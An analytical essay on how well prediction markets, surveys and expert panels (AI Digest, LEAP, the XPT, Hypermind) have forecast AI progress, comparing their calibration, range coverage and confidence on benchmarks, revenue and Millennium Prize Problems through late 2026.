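In October 2026 the psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a much larger study in the journal *PNAS*. They examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and two markets where people bet real money, Polymarket and Kalshi. On these two markets, a contract might pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of 70%. The forecasts covered 12 domains over ten years and were made a few hours to several years in advance.

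Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that this was true even early on, when little information was available. According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an article about the study on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because their resolution improved, meaning the crowds got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

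The economist Tabarrok praised the accuracy of prediction markets in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), writing, "Can't beat that." The economics blogger Decker disagreed in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026), arguing that a sports betting market can be perfectly calibrated and still provide no information. Foster and Hart made the same point about rain forecasts.

Decker's objection is sound, but a crowd that uses the whole scale and is calibrated throughout must be right more often when it is more confident. The markets' prices vary, so the *PNAS* result is good evidence that crowd confidence discriminates right from wrong across all subjects combined. It is much weaker evidence about any one subject, because errors in different subjects may cancel out.

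According to NEWSru.co.il, the crowds consistently overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those involving elections. Technology, one of the study's 12 domains, includes much more than AI, so the result may not hold for AI questions.

If it does hold, the direction of a forecast matters as well as its confidence. Suppose a crowd's probabilities for technology events are all 10 points too high. Events it puts at 80% then happen 70% of the time. Events it puts at 40% happen 30% of the time, so a hesitant "no" is right as often as a confident "yes". A reader who judged these forecasts by their distance from 50% would trust the "yes" much more. A forecast of 20% is as confident as one of 80%, but its "no" is right 90% of the time.

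This bias resembles the one in the 41 early Metaculus questions, where the crowd expected too many AI developments by their deadlines. It seems to conflict with the 2019 tournament, where the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks. The results may differ because an event can miss its deadline even when the technology is advancing quickly, for example if a company delays a product or no one submits an entry. A benchmark score depends more directly on the technology. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that the technology bias extends to forecasts of benchmark scores.

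Decker also found no consistent tendency for markets with more money at stake to be more accurate. That comparison can't show whether the money itself affects accuracy, because people may bet more on events that are easier or harder to predict. He therefore studied money that entered markets for reasons unrelated to the events being predicted. Polymarket traders who win a bet tend to spend the winnings on the kinds of markets they already used, so a win on an election can bring extra money into weather markets. He found that this extra money didn't change prices or accuracy in the short run, but notes that the prospect of a bigger market may still encourage traders to build better forecasting methods.

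### AI contracts on prediction markets

Large studies of prediction markets can leave it unclear how well the markets do on AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket, but it sorts Polymarket's contracts by the words in their titles and puts technology launches under "Other". That category makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's markets and also includes celebrity events and memes, so even a very accurate figure for it would be weak evidence about AI.

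Ambiguous wording can also make a contract's price a poor measure of traders' confidence about AI. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would be the "top-ranked AI model" on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't name the leaderboard, benchmark or organisation that would determine the ranking. A trader certain that this version was best might have paid only 60 cents, for fear that Kalshi would use a ranking that put another model first. Another trader, with no view on which model was better, might have paid 95 cents after working out which leaderboard Kalshi was likely to use.

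Similarly, Mayland's 2% on the Millennium Prize question came mostly from the Clay Institute's waiting period. Well-calibrated prices on such contracts would show that traders are good at predicting rankings and how an exchange will apply its rules. Testing whether they can also predict how fast AI will advance would require contracts whose outcomes depend on that.

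## How often do forecasters' ranges for AI progress contain the outcome?

Questions about quantities let us measure how far off a forecast was, which yes-or-no questions don't. If someone's 90% range for a test score is 10% to 20%, a result of 21% is a near miss, but a result of 50% suggests that they misunderstood how fast scores could rise. One of the first public contests on AI progress produced a miss of about that size.

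### Two benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best known were MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

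When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, the crowd forecast 12.7% for June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU the crowd forecast 57.1%, and the outcome was 67.5%. Both outcomes fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, while the outcomes on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, fell inside. The intervals missed two of the four outcomes, but 90% intervals should miss only about one in ten.

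The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so some ranges may have been narrower than they wanted.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with other people's a year later (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The best scores by June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's new MATH forecast contained the outcome, but its MMLU forecast missed badly again. The median of that MMLU forecast was 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated that combining two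 existing methods would already give 74.2%.

Forecasters had an easier task in the second year, because the MATH score rose by 19 points, compared with 43 in the first. They had also just seen how far a score could jump. Steinhardt mostly credits practice at calibration for his own advantage over the experts in the XPT, and says novices tend to underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. With only two outcomes, we can't tell which of these mattered most.

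They also can't show that his reasoning was right. He had listed the improvements he expected on MATH, and several of them happened. But he forgot that newer models would train on more data and that a new model might have less training specific to mathematics than the previous record-holder. The first oversight made his forecast too low and the second made it too high, so they partly cancelled out.

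Hypermind's forecasts for later years fared worse. In 2021 its crowd expected a MATH score of 52% by June 2025. By January 2025 the best score had reached 94.8%, the figure Metaculus used to settle Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The best public data on individual ranges come from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI trends, opened in December 2024. The 421 participants forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

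The respondents were far from typical of the public, or even of AI experts. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

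Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast of a quantity. The table lists the questions from highest coverage to lowest.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Number of 80% ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
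| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |

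Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome. For revenue and public concern combined, about 65% did. The figure for the finance chiefs who forecast stock returns was 36%.

The 81% figure comes from 684 ranges but only five outcomes. Everyone who forecast Cybench faced the same surprise, so adding respondents would improve the measurement of how opinions varied more than of how well people judge their uncertainty. If two or three more benchmarks had produced similar surprises that year, the same people would have looked overconfident.

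Ranges were optional, and only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. People who gave a range are probably more used to thinking in probabilities than those who skipped it, so coverage might have been lower if AI Digest had required one from everyone.

The OSWorld coverage figure may also be too high. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, but its appendix still discusses 66.3%. If the coverage calculation also used 66.3%, some of the ranges counted as correct ended below the revised outcome.

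A median forecast can be accurate when individual forecasts are not, as happened on FrontierMath. The median there was within a point of the outcome, but forecasters' ranges contained the outcome less often than on SWE-Bench Verified, where the median was seven points too high. The survey was already open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard forecast before o3 and 275 forecast after it. Epoch AI found that the median before o3 was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The combined median was accurate partly because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

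Part of the error on revenue came from the question itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. Many respondents who explained their forecasts had extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth.

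Respondents underestimated how much money AI companies would make, but they expected public concern to rise much more than it did, perhaps because people who worry about AI overestimate how soon others will. Wider ranges would have helped with both forecasts.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The 30% median implies 70% confidence that the weapons rating would not rise, so respondents were most confident on the only question they got wrong, although three questions are far too few to establish a pattern.

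Epoch AI found no clear difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group's average forecasting score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the 2025 outcomes weren't consistently closer to either group's predictions.

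### How much uncertainty do LEAP's experts express?

LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. LEAP pays participants and gives prizes for accuracy, so they have some reason to report what they believe.

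For most quantities, panelists gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th and 75th bound a 50% range, which should miss the outcome half the time, so its coverage isn't directly comparable with that of AI Digest's 80% ranges.

Murphy and colleagues wanted to know how much of the spread in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between them. They fitted a distribution to each expert's three numbers and mixed the distributions together. They then used a standard identity:

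total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' average forecasts

Across all the questions that asked for ranges, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement among them for 51%. The split varied by question. For the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI, the experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The experts expressed more uncertainty about later dates, and the standard deviation of the mixed distribution grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030.

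An even split among experts suggests that they are too sure of themselves. Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of 30% and another expects 70%, and each gives a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expects a squared error of 100, but their average squared error will be at least 400 whatever the score is, because they can't both be close.

The same arithmetic applies to a panel. The experts' average squared error equals the variance of their forecasts around the panel's mean, plus the squared error of the mean itself. If the experts' disagreement is already as large as the uncertainty they express, any error in the mean makes their ranges too narrow on average.

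This argument doesn't require known outcomes, so it can be applied to questions about 2030 and 2040, but it isn't conclusive. Three percentiles only loosely constrain the tails of someone's distribution, so the 49% depends on the shape that the researchers chose. Some of the disagreement may also come from typing errors or from different readings of a question. A few extreme answers can add a lot of variance, so the total may be a poor guide to the typical expert.

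### LEAP's forecasts so far

Several of the quantities that LEAP asked about have already passed the panel's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of the forecasts with events up to October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has published other comparisons.

| Quantity | LEAP forecast | What has happened |
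|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
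| Share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The largest error is on FrontierMath. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to solve three-quarters of the problems by 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The score passed 90% with more than four years left before the deadline.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure almost immediately. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The problem set changes over time, which may explain the difference between the two reported scores. It was also very small, and a reader of the Institute's article pointed out that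 GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and a forecast of 14% meant about two correct solutions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked forecasters about it on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of an Anthropic model.

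These comparisons use medians, and a good median should be too low half the time. To judge whether LEAP's ranges are wide enough, we need to know how many outcomes fell above panelists' 75th percentiles. The Institute doesn't appear to have published that number or any other report on the panel's accuracy. After the LiveCodeBench result, it wrote that it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters.

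Todd, a LEAP panelist, counts three of his forecasts as inside his ranges so far and two as misses, both because he expected much slower progress. He presents this as a record of underestimation. The direction of the misses supports that, but his coverage is about right if these are the 50% ranges that LEAP collects, since a calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain two or three outcomes in five. Some of the three successes could still become misses, because they include forecasts for the end of 2026, such as a time horizon of about 5 to 9 hours.

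Checking forecasts before their target dates also biases the results toward underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, but we won't know whether it was too high until 2030. Todd's median for revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may still prove too high, as may many LEAP forecasts that nobody has reason to write about yet. The FrontierMath forecast was still far off, but we can't use a list of early failures to estimate how often the panel underestimates progress.

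Evidence on how panelists responded to the surprises is limited. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, which asked participants to rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. These small increases in the averages don't show whether participants also became less sure.

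### Why did the 2025 survey come out better than LEAP?

As a group, AI Digest's respondents predicted the FrontierMath score almost perfectly, but the forecasts of LEAP's panelists, who began about six months later, were far too low. One obvious difference is the date being forecast. AI Digest asked only about the end of 2025, when the score was about 40%. LEAP's worst misses were for 2026 and later, and the score rose from 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026.

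A change in the pace of progress can make even a good forecaster's predictions look poor. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would stay below 15 hours. By early March, as she recounts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

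But the date is only part of the explanation. Todd's LEAP forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score had passed 32% by the end of 2025, so a typical panelist's forecast was too low even before the rapid gains of 2026.

The two groups also saw different starting points. AI Digest updated its survey to show o3's score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own tests. LEAP showed its panelists a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's tests of a later model, o4-mini. Epoch AI's results tend to be lower than OpenAI's, and it scored o3 at 18.7%. Someone who had just seen a jump from 2% to 24% had more reason to expect further jumps than someone who saw 19% in the middle of 2025.

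Recruitment probably mattered as well. AI Digest's respondents mostly expected human-level AI within a few years. LEAP's median expert in 2026, using a somewhat different definition, expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it came before 2100. A group that expects fast progress will forecast benchmark scores well in a period of fast progress, whether or not it knows much about the benchmarks. The evidence is mixed, though, because AI Digest respondents who expected human-level AI earlier did about as well as those who expected it later. But even the later group was optimistic compared with LEAP's experts, since 90% of all AI Digest respondents expected human-level AI by 2040.

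Todd offers another explanation for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. That forecast can be a sensible best guess, but a narrow range around it is a mistake. If the slow trend leads to a score of 30% and the fast one to 80%, a forecaster torn between them might say 55%, but a range of 45% to 65% would exclude both of the outcomes they consider most likely.

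Todd also treated percentage points as equal steps. A benchmark score tends to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top. He came to see a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who expects two more points after a two-point rise will give a range that is too low as well as too narrow.

The results of the 2026 AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2026, should help to distinguish between these explanations. If its respondents' forecasts are also far too low, the year was probably the main cause. If they do well again while LEAP's forecasts for the same date are too low, the difference more likely comes from who answered and what information they had.

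### Did narrower ranges come with smaller errors?

Coverage shows whether ranges were wide enough on average, but not whether a narrow range deserves more trust than a wide one. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts gave 90% ranges for when AI would reach various milestones. By the time of the article, only one range had failed, because AI still couldn't beat people at the video game Angry Birds. That record would be much less impressive if the ranges spanned decades than if they were a few years wide.

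Nobody appears to have published a test of whether narrower ranges for AI progress went with smaller errors, either across forecasters or across questions. Epoch AI gives coverage for each question in the 2025 survey but not the width of the ranges. Murphy and colleagues say they will summarise the gap between each panelist's 25th and 75th percentiles in future work. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

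The limited evidence is mixed. In 2022 Hypermind's distribution for MATH was narrower than Steinhardt's and did better, but its MMLU forecast missed badly. In the XPT, AI experts' medians for 2024 were closer to their 95th percentiles than superforecasters' were. Steinhardt judged in 2023 that the experts would probably be more accurate, but he still thought they were overconfident. At the time, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU, whereas a calibrated 95th percentile would be exceeded about 5% of the time. The experts' 95th percentile for MATH was 95%, just above the eventual best score of 94.8%.

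The answers to AI Digest's survey and LEAP could settle the question if researchers analysed them person by person. They would need each forecast's lower end, best guess, upper end, date and outcome. The date matters because people who forecast before o3 knew much less than those who forecast a few weeks later.

They would then need a fair way to measure the width of a range. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so someone who expects 88% has little room above their best guess. Their range will tend to be narrow and their error small, even if they know nothing special about the benchmark. Converting scores to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes much of this effect because it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For revenue, which grows by multiples, plain logarithms would be enough.

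Researchers could compare each person's narrow ranges with their wide ones, or compare different people's ranges for the same question. Comparing different people can mislead when there are few questions. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so narrow ranges near the median missed the outcome, while some wide ranges contained it. On RE-Bench, the median was almost exactly right, so a narrow range near it contained the outcome and was more useful than a wide one. With only seven outcomes, the result would depend mainly on how many surprises happened to occur in 2025.

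LEAP's data are better suited to this test because the same people answer new questions every month, on subjects from electricity use to drug discovery, and often forecast the same quantity for several dates. Researchers could adjust for how wide each person's ranges usually are, an effect Del Negro found to be large and persistent among economists, and examine the remaining variation in width. They should also compare forecasts with the same time horizon, because the experts give wider ranges for 2030 than for 2025 and errors usually grow with the horizon.

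## On the same AI question, are the more confident forecasters more accurate?

AI Digest and LEAP asked different people different questions, so we can't learn much from their results about which kind of forecaster to believe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions, and the superforecasters were more confident in their AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half from each group. Forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

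Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type (superforecasters or experts). The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after more debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. People typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

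By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to each of four AI results. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event that happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
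|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly, and the more confident group did worse. On the Olympiad question, the log scores were −3.77 for the superforecasters and −2.45 for the experts, where higher is better. The tournament had asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so the superforecasters' 2.3% means they thought 2025 was too early. They may still have expected AI to win eventually.

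These results don't yet show that confidence is a bad sign. Both groups leaned towards "no" every time, and when two forecasters lean the same wrong way, the more confident one always scores worse. Because AI succeeded at the 2025 Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score was worse by 0.119. If AI had fallen short, their score would have been better, but only by about 0.007. Across similar questions, the superforecasters' 2.3% would therefore earn a better average score than the other group's 8.6% only if such events happened less than about once in 18 questions.

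Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's 2023 comparison as further evidence, because it found that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated while superforecasters still expected too little progress. But the comparison used MATH and MMLU, as the XPT did, so it adds little to the XPT's results.

### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

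The questions about green technology help to explain the tie. Both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

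The superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. We can infer less about the experts' habits, because the climate experts and the AI experts were presumably different people.

A habit can make one forecaster more accurate than another on most questions and still leave the two equally accurate overall. In a simplified example, Ruth and Omar each answer 38 questions about whether something dramatic will happen. Ruth says 3% every time and Omar says 15%.

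| Events that happen | Ruth's Brier score | Omar's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 38 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 3 of 38 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 4 of 38 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 8 of 38 | 0.199 | 0.170 |

Neither Ruth nor Omar can tell which events will happen, so their ranking depends only on how many do. Ruth is slightly more accurate if three happen, and Omar is if four do. If those four all concern AI, Ruth beats Omar on each of the other 34 questions but loses badly on those four. Someone who saw only their total scores would conclude that it doesn't matter which of them to ask about AI.

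Expecting little change was a strong strategy in the XPT. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The same strategy has worked on some questions about AI's effects. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, even though they underestimated the technology. On this evidence, a superforecaster's confident forecast of little change deserves more trust on questions about jobs than on questions about benchmarks.

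The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile on a bell curve. The Institute found weak evidence that medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

A median gives confident people no extra influence. If the person who said 2% had said 0.1%, the median would almost always be the same. The gain from combining forecasts therefore didn't depend on working out whose confidence to trust. Giving the confident participants more weight might have helped further or done harm, but we can't tell which from a comparison of group averages.

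### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

By 2025 the two groups' forecasts had moved closer together. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress overall. Superforecasters expected more on some questions, such as what share of drug sales in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs.

The agreement was especially close on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers collected between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Other forecasters had answered similar questions. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 of AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Metaculus members answered two more, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and one written by a member, isinlor (2020), *Will the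 next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 277 LEAP experts | AI solves a problem or substantially assists, and the Clay Mathematics Institute reports that someone has found a solution | Medians of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 |
| 58 LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median of 20.5% by 2030; similar to the experts for the other dates |
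| 1,022 members of the public on LEAP | The same | Similar to the experts |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median date of about 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus members | AI working independently resolves a problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median date of December 2035 |
| 230 Metaculus members | AI solves the next Millennium Prize Problem that anyone solves | 38% |

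AI solved two of the problems in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours, and that another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

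On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the next day independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

The people who gave AI a low chance by 2027 were therefore wrong in the ordinary sense of the words, but they will probably be right under LEAP's rules. LEAP requires a report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people did part of the work, three of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have existed without it. The Clay Institute's own rules require publication in a qualifying outlet and general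 acceptance by mathematicians, in addition to the two-year wait.

If LEAP's organisers follow those rules, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland assumed they would, a proof that a journal publishes in early 2027 can't count before early 2029. It could miss even the 2030 deadline, because the only earlier prize came more than seven years after the solution appeared. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) notes that the Riemann proof arrived without an explanatory paper. Alpöge also guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the five specialists would have both contributions to discuss.

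The choice between the two readings reverses the ranking of forecasters for 2027:

| Chance given for the end of 2027 | Brier score if LEAP's answer is "no" | Brier score if the 2026 proofs count |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Mayland) | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 7% (Todd) | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| 10% (median expert) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 44.5% (expert at the 90th percentile) | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Mayland's 2% came mostly from the two-year wait, and his 40% for 2030 was about twice the median. Todd's 7% came from expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He now calls his forecast "woefully off", although it would score very well under LEAP's rules. The two numbers are similar, so readers need the explanations to tell that Mayland was confident about an institution's procedures and Todd about the limits of AI.

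The wording also makes it hard to compare the groups by date. The researchers' forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. The Metaculus members' forecast of 2035 looks much better, and their question was harder to satisfy, since it required an AI working independently and a journal publication. But only 17 people answered it, and someone whose median is 2054 might still have given AI a 15% chance of succeeding by 2026.

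### Equally confident on opposite sides

LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave such similar answers that comparing the groups can't show whether confidence helped. Within the groups, though, people disagreed. A tenth of the experts gave AI at least a 95% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another tenth gave it 10% or less. These experts were about equally confident, since the high answers were at least 45 points from 50% and the low ones at least 40. After the 2026 proofs, the experts who gave the high answers will almost certainly be right, but a reader in 2025 couldn't have identified them from their confidence alone.

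The experts' reasons would have been more useful, though they weren't easy to judge either. A mathematician who gave a low probability wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative work at all. Others who gave low probabilities pointed out that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and that AI was solving less than 10% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Those who gave high probabilities cited the Olympiad gold medals, the rise in FrontierMath scores and the fact that computers can check mathematics. Both sides had evidence, and the mathematician knew the subject better than most.

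Part of the disagreement came from how panelists interpreted the phrase "substantial assistance" in the question. Murphy and colleagues report that panelists with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those with low forecasts read the phrase more strictly.

Many of the low forecasts also relied on the base rate, which was one of the seven problems solved in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another one, with or without AI, was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's first two answers, 10% and 20%, are almost the same, though this may be a coincidence. For dates up to 2030, the median expert was therefore about as optimistic as someone who knew the history of the prize, assumed that AI would contribute to any solution and expected no change in the pace of mathematics.

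### Company leaders and sceptics

Panelists also had to weigh confident statements that came without probabilities. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind would solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems.

OpenAI's proof came about 20 months after Hassabis's remark. A strict grader would mark him wrong, because his deadline passed in July 2026 and another company solved the problem first. The same grader could hardly score the Clay president's statement, which had no deadline. Yet a reader who believed Hassabis would have been much better prepared for September 2026 than one who believed the Clay president. Grading only the statements that are specific enough to be proved wrong can make the more informative speaker look worse.

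Leaders also make vague statements. Hassabis said in 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with the help of AI, a statement that no outcome could prove wrong.

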